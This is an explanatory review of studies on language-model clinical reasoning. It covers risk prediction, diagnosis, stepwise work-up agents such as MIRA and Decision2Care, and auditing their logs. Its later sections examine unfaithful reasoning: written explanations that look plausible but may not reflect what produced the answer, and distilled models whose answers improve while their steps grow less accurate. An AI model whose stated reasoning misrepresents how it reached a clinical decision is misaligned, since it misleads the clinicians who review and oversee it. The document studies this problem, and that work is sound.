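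The F1 scores, which here weight the three risk levels equally, were nearly the same: 0.422 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.414 for o3 and 0.412 for Llama 3.1. A gap like this between accuracy and F1 can arise when a model does well on the most common risk level and badly on the others, which would be a serious problem if it missed high-risk patients.

The reasoning models also wrote far more. For readmission risk, o3's explanations averaged 1,112 words, compared with 54 for the models without built-in reasoning. At 250 words a minute, a doctor would need more than four minutes to read an average o3 explanation.

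For risk prediction, Liao and colleagues asked the model a yes-or-no question and calculated the risk from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", so the output was a typed decision rather than prose. EHR-R1-72B averaged an AUROC of 0.95 on 18 such tasks, but the experiment comparing direct answers with reasoning didn't include these tasks.

If a hospital has enough past patients, a specialised model trained on its structured data looks like the best starting point. The hospital should also check whether the model's predicted risks are accurate, because AUROC only measures how well a model ranks patients. A model could rank every patient correctly and still estimate each patient's risk at twice its true value.

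### Diagnosis

Reasoning models look stronger at diagnosing patients. Liao and colleagues also tested models on hospital patients with one of four abdominal diseases, including appendicitis and pancreatitis. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.884 at naming the disease, close to EHR-R1's 0.891, while MedGemma-27B, a medical model without built-in reasoning, scored 0.794. But when the models had to give detailed diagnosis codes for the same patients, MedGemma scored higher than DeepSeek-R1, 0.286 to 0.260.

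On the 300 discharge summaries, o3 matched the main diagnosis for 90% of patients. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 both matched 85%, so built-in reasoning alone didn't guarantee an advantage. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues used software that counted a diagnosis as correct if its meaning was close enough to the recorded one, so some near misses may have been counted as correct. They found no statistically significant differences between the models, but their test used only three task scores per model and was very unlikely to detect any. Every model had to explain its diagnosis, so this study didn't compare direct answers with reasoning either.

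The most prominent evidence comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026). Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on written cases, and its successor o1 on 76 randomly selected patients from Beth Israel Deaconess's emergency department.

For each patient, o1, GPT-4o and two senior doctors in internal medicine listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the model had only the health record and the limited information available to the physicians at the time. Two other senior doctors scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. These are the shares of patients for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

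| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded with 51 patients and the two physicians with 42 and 38. By admission, it succeeded with only two more patients than the better physician. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at the third. The two scorers gave the same rating only 54% of the time, so all of these figures are somewhat noisy.

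The physicians in this comparison were internists giving a second opinion from text, not emergency specialists treating the patient. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and note that emergency doctors often have to decide who needs immediate treatment or a bed before they know the diagnosis. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang (2026, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*) that the models are very good at integrating information a physician has gathered, but not at other parts of the job, such as examining the patient or calling people for more information.

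The study also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. o1 did better than GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning, but the two models differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't test o1 with its reasoning turned off.

Results on the written cases were mixed. On 70 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview listed the exact diagnosis or one very close to it 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. On six older cases that had never been made public, its lead over GPT-4 was small and not statistically significant. It was also only slightly better at estimating the probability of a disease before and after a test.

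In another experiment, doctors graded how well o1-preview documented its reasoning on 20 teaching cases, each divided into four stages. It got full marks on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for senior physicians. Yet its lists of possible diagnoses did not include significantly more of the dangerous ones that a doctor must not miss. A reader who judged the system by its write-ups could easily overestimate its advantage in catching these diagnoses, which matters most for safety.

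In the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) claimed superhuman performance in every experiment. In the *Science* version, they drop the word "superhuman" and acknowledge that the gains over earlier models were not always robust.

For diagnosis, the evidence favours using a capable reasoning model. It is much weaker on whether the reasoning itself makes the answers more accurate, and it doesn't show that the clinician has to see the reasoning for the answer to be accurate.

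### Management

Reasoning models had their largest lead in decisions about what to do next. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview on five vignettes based on real patients, using scoring guides that 25 experts helped develop. Its median score was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4, 41% for physicians who could use GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with conventional resources. The scores for GPT-4 and the physicians came from an earlier study of the same vignettes.

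The lead of more than 40 points is large, but it comes from five cases that people had already edited into readable descriptions. The scoring guides may also favor long answers that mention many sensible considerations. On real records, where EHR-R1 predicted treatments and tests as well as diagnoses, reasoning added only 0.014 to its average score.

Management also depends heavily on doses, dates and lab values, and numbers were common in the faulty reasoning that Wu and colleagues examined.

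Wu et al., Liao et al. and Brodeur et al. all tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the gap between direct answers and reasoning may be different in current models. A hospital could measure this gap by running its own past cases through the same model with and without reasoning, and having clinicians grade the advice without knowing which answers used reasoning.

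## Systems that work up a patient in steps

In most of the evaluations so far, the model received a set of information and only had to interpret it. A doctor with a new patient starts with far less and has to decide what to examine and which tests to order, and each result affects what she does next. Doctors call this process a work-up, and some language-model systems now attempt all of it.

### The loop

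These systems are agents, and they work in a loop:

1. The model reads the findings so far. At the start, these may be only the patient's account of what is wrong.
2. It chooses an action, such as examining the abdomen or ordering a blood test.
3. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the findings.
4. The model reads the updated findings and chooses again, until it gives a diagnosis or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

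If sₜ stands for the findings after t steps, and M for the model, each round is

actionₜ = M(sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + result of actionₜ

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, describes their task as acting on incomplete evidence rather than making a single prediction. An agent also receives new facts about the patient between steps, unlike a model that only writes out its reasoning. If the agent's working diagnosis is appendicitis and a scan shows a normal appendix, the scan result goes into the findings even though it contradicts that diagnosis.

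Some stepwise systems don't let the model choose its actions. *AeroSpectra Sentinel* (Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes an asthma prototype that always runs the same five prompts in a fixed order and passes each output to the next prompt.

Researchers usually test agents on past patients. When the agent orders a scan, the software looks up the report in the patient's record. If the hospital never did that scan, the software has nothing to return. The missing report may itself indirectly help the agent, because the patient's original doctors probably had a reason for skipping the scan.

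### From Llama 2 to MIRA

An early large test gave poor results. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, used the records of 2,400 real emergency patients with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) or pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas). The researchers tested three versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta. They first gave the models all the information needed for a diagnosis, then made them start from the patient's history and request everything else:

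| Model | Accuracy with all information provided | Accuracy when the model requested it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

Doctors did much better. On 80 of the patients, with all the information provided, German doctors in training averaged 87.5% and a senior American doctor scored 92.5%.

The models lost accuracy partly because they stopped too early. OASST, for example, requested pancreatic enzymes for only 56.5% of the patients with pancreatitis, although these blood tests are a standard way to diagnose it. The models also misinterpreted results. When the researchers supplied a test's normal range and asked whether a result was low, normal or high, Llama 2 Chat correctly labelled only 26.5% of the low results. The models also tried to use a tool that did not exist once every two to five patients.

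The data agreement barred Hager and colleagues from sending these records to outside companies, so they could not test GPT-4. Their results describe open models that are now three years old, but later researchers reused the study's patients, its rules for scoring a diagnosis and its practice of starting from the history alone.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, a later system that questions a simulated patient, then orders tests and treatments in a virtual health record. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that MIRA has eleven tools with more than 85,000 options in total, and that its underlying model was already outdated when the paper came out in June 2026.

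The website AI Directory puts MIRA's accuracy across eight conditions at 87.1% and the physicians' at 78.1%. The physicians' figure looks right. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that four board-certified physicians correctly diagnosed 225 of 290 patients (77.6%) from the same study, excluding those with pancreatic cancer.

MIRA-v2, an adaptation that can run on a hospital's own servers, estimates how far to trust a diagnosis by working up the same patient five times and measuring how well the five answers agree. This applies self-consistency to a whole work-up and takes five times as much computation as a single one.

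Nori and colleagues developed a third system, which simulates a panel of physicians who decide together on the next question or test. They also turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters in which the system has to ask for each finding. Bao and colleagues report that the system was more accurate than generalist physicians, both on published cases and on real emergency patients. Because a language model plays all the physicians, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate doctors.

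All of these systems leave a transcript. For the agents that Hager and colleagues tested, it contains the model's text, its requests and the results. MIRA's transcript also includes the conversation with the simulated patient and the treatment orders, and a simulated panel's can include the physicians' discussion. The software logs each request, so a reviewer can trust the transcript to show what the agent did, including whether it requested pancreatic enzymes.

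The transcript is a less reliable record of why the agent made each decision. The model's explanation may leave out the finding that led to a decision. This can happen with written reasoning in any stepwise design. Bao and colleagues also point out that none of these agents record the options they weighed at each step in a form that a reviewer can quantify and re-run. Two agents could leave the same transcript even if one nearly ordered a chest scan and the other never considered it.

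### Diagnosis with part of the information

Final accuracy doesn't show how an agent reasoned about the patient midway, while it was choosing tests. In *ASCENT*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this intermediate reasoning from 1,238 US licensing exam questions. They divided each question into the sections of a medical record, such as the present illness, the physical examination and the lab results. At each step, the answer key lists the conditions a clinician would suspect so far, with reasons. This produced 3,078 problems, about two and a half per exam question.

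Reasoning models that did well on the full exam questions still had considerable room for improvement on these problems, and general-purpose models did worse. Scores fall partly because an exam question offers a few options with one right answer, whereas an ASCENT problem requires an open list of suspected conditions and penalises both omissions and extras. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had an F1 score of just 0.22 at the first step. Training Qwen models on ASCENT raised their overall F1 scores by between 0.05 and 0.11.

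Choi and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on the benchmark, but it may have had an advantage because it had also drafted part of the answer key. Physicians wrote the steps for 680 of the questions, and DeepSeek-R1 drafted them for the other 558. Reviewers with medical training checked every draft and left 57% of them unchanged.

In the main test, the model receives the clinicians' earlier impressions at every step, even if its own would have been wrong. This keeps the steps comparable, but it also prevents the model's mistakes from affecting later steps. The researchers ran a separate test in which errors could carry forward, and concluded that such errors remain a key challenge for clinical use. They also altered the earlier impressions and found that models trained on ASCENT used the medical content of those impressions. This is the intended behaviour, but it probably means that the models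 will also build on wrong impressions.

Rao and colleagues at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham found an even larger gap in performance between the beginning and the end of a case. Their study in *JAMA Network Open* (2026) tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 published cases, according to Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. They revealed each case in stages, and medical students graded the responses. Given all the information, every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But when the models had to list the possible diagnoses early on, all of them failed more than 80% of the time.

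The second figure is less worrying if a list could fail for omitting one item from the reference list, since a doctor might still find such a list useful. In the test by Brodeur and colleagues, o1's five suggestions at triage included the right diagnosis for 67% of real patients, which is hard to reconcile with near-total failure at the start of a case. The Boston team also combined the stages into one score that penalises uneven performance. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, at 64%, and Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest score, at 78%, so newer models were better but not by a wide margin.

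The models in these two studies received the findings in a fixed order, and the Boston team moved its models to the next stage even if they had failed the previous one. An agent that chooses its own tests might never order the one that would have corrected a poor list of possible diagnoses.

### How mistakes add up

Suppose a work-up has ten steps, and each is right 97% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

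0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

and about one work-up in four contains a mistake. With twenty steps, the chance of getting everything right falls to 54%.

The steps in a real work-up are not independent, because the same model takes all of them using the same record. One misread result can cause errors in several steps, so mistakes cluster in fewer patients. At the extreme, 97% of patients would have no errors and the other 3% would have ten wrong steps. Those errors would be harder to spot because all ten steps would fit together. In the potassium case, an agent that relied on the old result might order a heart tracing, stop the lisinopril and avoid the antibiotic, and each step would make the others look more reasonable.

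The calculation also assumes that no mistake is ever put right. A doctor who suspects the wrong disease often finds out when a test comes back normal. If later results correct half of the mistakes, each step leaves a lasting error only 1.5% of the time, and the chance of finishing without one rises to

0.985¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

Whether a later step can catch an earlier mistake depends on the system's design. In Aueawatthanaphisut's asthma prototype, the fourth prompt checks for emergencies using a summary produced by the third. If that summary omits a low oxygen level, the fourth prompt may miss the danger. The prototype sensibly also has fixed rules that respond directly to critical values. An agent can order another test, but only if it still rates the diagnosis as uncertain enough to need one.

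### Decision2Care

In a preprint, Bao and colleagues measured how often later results corrected a mistake, using an agent, Decision2Care, that makes this easy to see. It works entirely through typed decisions, choosing among fixed options, and produces no written reasoning. Three of the researchers, Dyke Ferber, Jakob Kather and Daniel Truhn, had also worked on MIRA.

The model answers two kinds of question. A "Choice" offers a list of K options, and the model gives each a probability:

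p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K = 1

A "Noul" is a yes-or-no question, such as whether to order a lipase test now, and the model returns the probability that the answer is yes.

An ordinary program, the controller, then applies fixed rules. For a Choice between actions, it takes the most probable one. For a yes-or-no question, it acts if the probability is at least 0.5. A work-up goes like this:

1. The model reads the stored state, which at first contains the patient's history and sex.
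2. A Choice selects the next action: a physical examination, vital signs, lab tests, imaging, a review of home medicines, or the final diagnosis.
3. Further questions settle the details, such as which blood tests to order or which part of the body to scan.
4. The controller finds the recorded results and adds them to the state. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.
5. When the model selects the final diagnosis, a series of Choices leads through the diagnosis codes from broad chapters to a single code.

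The system logs each question, the state at that moment, the probabilities and the rule that the controller applied. A reviewer can restore any logged state, remove or change a result, and ask the question again.

The main model was Jev, which the company TypeSafe AI built to return probabilities. The researchers also tried Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general language model. They gave each option a letter and read off the model's log probability ℓ for each letter as the next piece of text, then converted these to probabilities:

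pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / (exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ_K))

Qwen reached 87.2% accuracy this way, compared with 86.5% for Jev, so the design doesn't depend on one company's model.

### Accuracy and speed

Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care and MIRA-v2 on 546 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, each with one of 12 diseases. They ran MIRA-v2 with three different language models and repeated every work-up five times:

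| System | Mean accuracy | Median time per work-up | Cost of 546 work-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 86.5% | 2.2 seconds | $1.31 |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 92.7 seconds | $20.50 |
| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 92.4 seconds | $69.10 |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 100.1 seconds | $79.70 |

Claude Sonnet 5's lead of 5.2 points means it correctly diagnosed about 28 more patients. For most hospitals, that would probably be worth an extra 15 cents per patient. The extra 90 seconds hardly matter during a work-up, since a real scan takes much longer. Speed matters more for review, where it makes it practical to rerun a case many times with different information.

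The comparison was also slightly unfair to MIRA-v2. Decision2Care received the history directly from the record, and in 164 of the 546 cases that history described some of what had already happened in the emergency department. MIRA-v2 had to question a simulated patient, whose instructions restricted what it could reveal about those events.

More than half of Decision2Care's shortfall against the two best versions of MIRA-v2 came from cholecystitis, which it diagnosed correctly 77.7% of the time. In most of the cases it got wrong, it recorded gallstones but missed the inflammation. Meditron, one of the medical models that Hager and colleagues tested with full information in 2024, had the same problem. Qwen reached 87.8% on cholecystitis with the same questions, so the problem doesn't seem to come from using typed decisions.

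Some of the other results come from very few patients. Decision2Care diagnosed all nine cases of meningitis in every run, but it was right about only 42.9% of the seven patients with bleeding around the brain. Every patient had one of the 12 diseases, so the 86.5% is weak evidence of how it would handle the wider range of patients who come to an emergency department.

The system's accuracy was fairly stable, changing by between −2.1 and +1.3 points across 14 variations in which the researchers reworded its questions, reordered the options or changed the format of the record. In 2024, asking WizardLM for the "main" instead of the "final" diagnosis had lowered its accuracy on cholecystitis by 10.6 points.

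### A pulmonary embolism, step by step

One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after gallbladder removal. The cause was a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), which doctors often miss.

Bao and colleagues asked the model for the probability of each of the 12 diseases, or none of them, after every step. From the history alone, it gave cholecystitis a probability of 0.89 and pulmonary embolism 0.05. This was a bad mistake, because the patient's gallbladder had been removed. The history mentioned cholecystitis as the reason for the operation, and the model apparently took it for the current problem. After an abdominal CT scan, the probability of pulmonary embolism was 0.45. The agent then ordered a chest CT scan, which raised it to 0.96.

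The researchers picked this case because a test had dramatically corrected an early mistake, so it isn't typical. Across all 546 patients, the system ranked the right disease first 71.4% of the time from the history alone and 93.3% by the end. In an average run, later results changed the leading disease from wrong to right in 22.7% of patients and from right to wrong in 0.7%.

These ranking results are higher than the 86.5% accuracy because the model only had to choose from 12 diseases and "other", whereas the final diagnosis required a specific code. Producing an open-ended list, as in the Boston study, is even harder.

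In 37% of the work-ups, at least one step raised the model's probability for the correct disease by 0.20 or more. In 75% of these work-ups, the largest rise followed a test that guidelines use to diagnose the disease, compared with about 30% for an action picked at random.

To see which results the diagnosis depended on, the researchers removed one type of information at a time from the finished charts and asked for the diagnosis again. Removing CT reports lowered accuracy by 24.4 points among the patients who had them. Removing routine blood tests, the physical examination or vital signs changed it by 1.3 points at most. In the 37 patients with pancreatitis who had results for the pancreatic enzymes lipase or amylase, removing these results lowered accuracy by 54 points, a net loss of 20 correct diagnoses. Removing anything else did not change accuracy for these patients.

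This result is reassuring because a doctor would also rely heavily on these enzymes to diagnose pancreatitis. If a system reached the same answers without them, researchers would need to explain how.

### Four confident errors

After each work-up, the model also estimated the probability that its diagnosis was right. If a hospital had accepted diagnoses with a confidence of at least 0.70 and sent the rest to a clinician, it would have accepted 269 of the 546 diagnoses, of which 265 (98.5%) were right. The clinician would have received 67 of the model's 71 errors.

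This did about as well as the agreement among five MIRA-v2 work-ups, at a small fraction of the cost. But 130 of the 269 accepted cases were appendicitis, which the agent almost always diagnosed correctly. Of the other accepted diagnoses, 97.1% were right. The accepted cases included only one of the 21 patients with pneumonia and none of the 13 with heart failure, so clinicians would still have to review nearly all of these patients. The researchers set the threshold to accept about half of these same cases, and a hospital would have to choose and test its own.

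In all four confident errors, the problem was in or near the gallbladder, and a single imaging report had raised the model's confidence from below 0.50 to above 0.70:

- A patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but the ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the agent adopted that diagnosis. It had never ordered pancreatic enzymes. When the researchers added the recorded lipase result, the diagnosis stayed the same but the confidence fell to 0.62, which would have sent the case to a clinician.
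- A patient with cholecystitis received a diagnosis of gallstones without inflammation.
- Another patient with cholecystitis received a diagnosis of a blocked bile duct.
- The last patient had already had surgery for cholecystitis when the CT scan took place. The report described bleeding after the operation, and the agent recorded that as the diagnosis. It was a real finding, though not the reason for the admission.

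When the researchers removed the report in question and asked again, the model gave the right diagnosis in three of the four cases. Removing a report helps to locate the mistake but doesn't prevent it, because someone has to know that the answer is wrong before deciding which report to remove, and removing CT reports from every patient's record would do far more harm than good. It would be more practical for a clinician to look again when one report accounts for most of the model's confidence. A second reading of the scan itself might also help, since the agent reads only the radiologist's written report.

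The researchers also replaced each disease's decisive results with normal ones and reran the whole work-up. The agent then matched the recorded diagnosis in only 22.2% of cases and reached a confidence of 0.70 in only 4.2%. It generally became less confident without that evidence, as a doctor would want.

### Treatment and the risk of death

Decision2Care recommends treatment in the same way. Yes-or-no questions cover 42 categories of medicine and 100 groups of procedures, and Choices then determine the drug, dose and route. Further questions check each order for problems. One patient with appendicitis was allergic to the antibiotic cefaclor. The agent first selected metronidazole with ceftriaxone, which is related to cefaclor, and the allergy check flagged the ceftriaxone. The check also flagged cefazolin in the second combination. The third, metronidazole with ciprofloxacin, passed, and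 a pharmacist could follow the whole sequence in seconds.

For patients whom every system had diagnosed correctly, Decision2Care ordered 97.0% of the treatments that the scoring guides called for, and MIRA-v2 ordered between 81.5% and 95.1%. In a separate evaluation, a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, rated 88.2% of Decision2Care's drug decisions as following guidelines, compared with 81.4% for the hospital's own first-day care.

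An agent can do well on the first measure by ordering a lot. Decision2Care requested 1.14 procedures per patient, compared with 0.67 to 0.88 for the versions of MIRA-v2, and a smaller share of its requests matched what the hospital did. It also ordered medicine to prevent blood clots for 63% of the 60 patients who received none on the first day. Some of these patients may have needed the medicine, but it can cause bleeding.

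Eight hours after each patient arrived, the agent also estimated their risk of death, with an AUROC of 0.871 for death within 30 days. On 72 selected cases, its estimates did not differ significantly from the average of three intensive care clinicians, although it had read only about half of the records that they had. With so few cases, a real difference could easily go undetected. The estimates may also partly reflect doctors' earlier decisions to limit treatment, which make death more likely and may be mentioned in the record.

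### What the log can and can't explain

Bao and colleagues call the system auditable, and its log lets a reviewer test whether a recorded value affected the advice, which written reasoning doesn't allow. In the potassium case, the doctor could see the old value in the model's reasoning but couldn't tell whether it had led to the advice. With a stored state, a reviewer could replace 5.9 with 4.3, ask the same question again, and see whether the recommendation changed.

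She would have to repeat this several times, because Jev can give different answers to the same question. Only 451 of the 546 patients received the same diagnosis in all five runs. If a diagnosis changes once after she removes a result, the change may be due to chance.

This test can also miss results that the model used. Suppose a patient's lipase and CT scan both point clearly to pancreatitis. The model might still make the diagnosis without either one, and a reviewer who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that it had used neither. She would have to remove both together, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of results.

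Even a perfect set of re-runs would show only which inputs change the output, not how the model weighed them. The log records a probability of 0.45 for pulmonary embolism after the abdominal scan, but not why it was 0.45 rather than 0.20. Readers also can't assume that 45% of such patients have the disease, because the researchers haven't yet checked the probabilities against actual rates. When the model gave cholecystitis a probability of 0.89 in a patient with no gallbladder, the log recorded the mistake precisely, but a reviewer still had to read the history to work out what had probably gone wrong.

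The sequence of diagnoses in the pulmonary embolism case comes from questions about the 12 diseases that the researchers put to the model separately, after the run. The controller never used those answers. It acted on the answer to a different question, about what to do next. The same model answered both from the same findings, so the answers are probably related, but the disease probabilities do not show that the agent ordered the chest scan because it suspected a clot.

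Decision2Care can't invent a test, as the models of 2024 did, because the controller offers only real ones. But it also can't suggest anything missing from the menu or raise a concern that no question covers. Its checks on drug orders cover allergies, doses for patients with poor kidney function, bleeding risk, and duplication of medicines the patient already takes. They don't cover whether two drugs together could raise potassium. If the agent prescribed trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to a patient on lisinopril, it might have considered this danger when it chose the drug, but the log could show four passed checks and nothing about potassium.

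## Whether the written reasoning is what produced the answer

A doctor who reads a model's reasoning can ask whether each step is medically correct, whether the steps support the conclusion, and whether they produced the answer. A yes to one of these questions is little evidence of a yes to the others.

Suppose a family doctor sends a man to hospital with a letter that says "probable heart attack". The model writes that he has chest pain, that his troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) is high, and that he is probably having a heart attack. A cardiologist can confirm both findings and agree that they support the diagnosis. But the model may have taken the diagnosis from the letter, and it might have given the same answer if the troponin had been normal. Checking this requires changing the troponin result, or deleting "probable heart attack" from the letter, and running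 the model again, because a closer reading of the reasoning can't settle it.

A false step can also produce the answer, as the old potassium value may have done in the first example. Even when every step is true, the steps may not support the conclusion. For example, chest pain and a history of smoking are not enough to diagnose a heart attack.

Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies from three commercial models to 30 medical questions that people had posted online. The physicians rated ChatGPT's replies as the most accurate and complete, but the laypeople rated all three models about equally well. Faithfulness is harder to judge than accuracy or completeness,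 because even a physician can't tell from a reply what produced it.

### Better answers with worse steps

Developers often train a small model on worked solutions from a larger one, a process called distillation. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the small model's reasoning steps. They trained Qwen3-8B on solutions that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written for US medical licensing questions, then gave it 1,273 new questions. Another language model, Kimi-K2.6, judged the steps of one solution per question. It received the question, the correct answer and a single step, and was told to ignore tone and judge only the facts. A clinician also judged a sample of 150 steps without knowing which model had written them.

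| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one answer per question | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy of the most frequent of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% |
| Steps with a factual error, according to Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Steps with a factual error, according to the clinician | 27.4% | 40.7% |

The larger model's own steps had far fewer errors, with 17.3% wrong according to Kimi and 2.4% according to the clinician. These rates depend heavily on who judges. The increase ranged from 7.7 to 19.8 points across the other combinations of judge and prompt. The direction of the change is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that half of the steps were wrong.

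A correct answer didn't guarantee correct steps. On the 784 questions the model got right both before and after training, the error rate in its steps still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

The gain in accuracy came mostly from questions the model had nearly got right. Training corrected the most frequent answer on 159 questions, and on 123 of these the right option had already been the second most frequent. A modest shift in how often the model chose each option was enough to correct these answers, and it probably required much less medical knowledge than explaining correctly why the other options were wrong.

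The error rate rose fastest in steps that proposed or compared diagnoses, from 31.1% to 61.8%. Some of these errors may not be real mistakes, because a judge who knows the final diagnosis could mark a reasonable early suspicion as wrong. When Kimi judged 500 of the questions without seeing the correct answers, the overall error rate still rose from 28.8% to 46.2%. The amount of cautious wording barely changed, so a reader could not have detected the increase from the tone.

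Distillation doesn't always have this effect. The increase was smaller in larger models, and Mistral-7B, which was much weaker before distillation, improved in both its answers and its steps. A hospital that plans to show a distilled model's reasoning should have clinicians check a sample of the steps, because the accuracy score can't replace that check.

In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model better reasoning steps. They turned recommendations from American clinical guidelines into decision trees, with conditions such as "age 65 or over", and then into short programs that take a patient's details and return the recommendation. They ran the programs on generated patients to get correct answers, and used a language model to put the path through each program into words. Some questions changed one patient detail and asked how the recommendation would change. They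 trained Qwen3.5-9B on this material to produce MedGuideX-9B.

Reasoning recall is the share of a clinician's reasoning steps that also appear in the model's explanation. On a set of published case reports, MedGuideX-9B had a recall of 62.8%, compared with 50.8% for GPT-5. But it got only 41.4% of the final diagnoses right, compared with 55.0% for GPT-5. A system can therefore cover more of the expected reasoning and still be wrong more often. Recall can also overstate the quality of the reasoning, because false steps don't lower it. Another language model did the scoring.

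Two physicians then compared the explanations on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. Excluding ties, they preferred MedGuideX's explanations 92.3% of the time for completeness, but were almost evenly split on clarity. They also preferred MedGuideX's 85% of the time for "faithfulness", which here meant sticking to the evidence in the case. This is useful, but the physicians could not tell whether that evidence had produced the diagnosis.

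The training method also doesn't show whether the written reasoning produced the answer. The training text describes the path each program followed to its recommendation, much as MYCIN printed the rules it had applied to reach its conclusions. But MedGuideX doesn't run those programs when it answers. It has learned to write text that resembles their paths, and the computation behind its answer may be quite different.

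### Scoring how well the steps fit together

To judge whether steps support a conclusion, a reviewer has to read them together. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a scoring guide in which raters give a score from 1 to 5 in each of seven domains: factual accuracy, reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, use of time, uncertainty, safety and communication.

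The reasoning domain includes a score for validity, which depends on whether each step follows from the evidence and the steps before it. The steps don't need strict proof, because doctors usually reason from probabilities. An explanation scores 2 if it has several unsupported inferences, 3 if it has one or two questionable inferences that leave the main conclusion intact, and 4 if it supports all its important inferences. "He has chest pain and smokes, so he is having a heart attack" would score low even if both findings were true.

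Raters score completeness separately, so they can also mark down an otherwise sound explanation that never considers a dangerous alternative. In the domain on time, they check whether the model orders events correctly and notices trends. Clinicians have to prepare a key for each case beforehand, listing the important findings and actions.

The rubric also flags safety-critical errors separately, so high scores elsewhere cannot cancel them. An average score can make a model look much safer than it is, as it would have in a test by Ismail and colleagues on five difficult scenarios. A companion review, *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), reports that models in that test met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the safety-critical ones.

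Nobody has yet tested whether different raters would give the same scores with the new rubric. Agreement between raters was 0.53 to 0.64 for IDEA, an older guide to grading doctors' notes, and 0.84 for a revised version. A score of 1 would be perfect agreement.

Language models could do the rating more cheaply, but simple agreement figures can overstate their reliability. Two raters who each approve 90% of steps at random will agree on 82% of them. The review by Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo cites an audit of 21 such language-model raters in which simple agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than agreement adjusted for chance. This overstatement is also a reason to value the clinician's sample in the distillation study, even though it was small.

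Even a more reliable rubric could not measure faithfulness. Guides like IDEA rest on the assumption that a trainee's written reasoning describes how she thought. A rater who applies one to a language model scores only the text. If one model relied on the troponin and another copied the diagnosis from the letter, both could write the same paragraph and receive the same score. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo state that a score for reasoning does not show what caused the answer, and that finding out requires an experiment.

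### Removing the evidence that a step cites

Researchers can test faithfulness by removing something from the model's input, adding something misleading to it, or cutting the reasoning short. Each method tests something slightly different.

Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 licensing exam questions. Each model could write up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to quote a phrase from the question word for word. The researchers then masked the quoted phrases one at a time and asked the question again. Masking a phrase changed the answer only about 10% of the time.

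They also found that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. They take this as a likely sign of unfaithful reasoning, but the evidence is weak. The models began with accuracies of 86% to 92%, so the correction rate is based on only 8 to 14 wrong answers per model. The difference was statistically clear only for ChatGPT.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on 150 questions with six models, including GPT-4o-mini and the medical model MedGemma-27B. Each model answered a question q and named a set C of clinical concepts behind its answer A(q). The researchers removed each concept c from the question in turn and calculated a Causal Faithfulness Score:

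CFS = |{c ∈ C : A(q without c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

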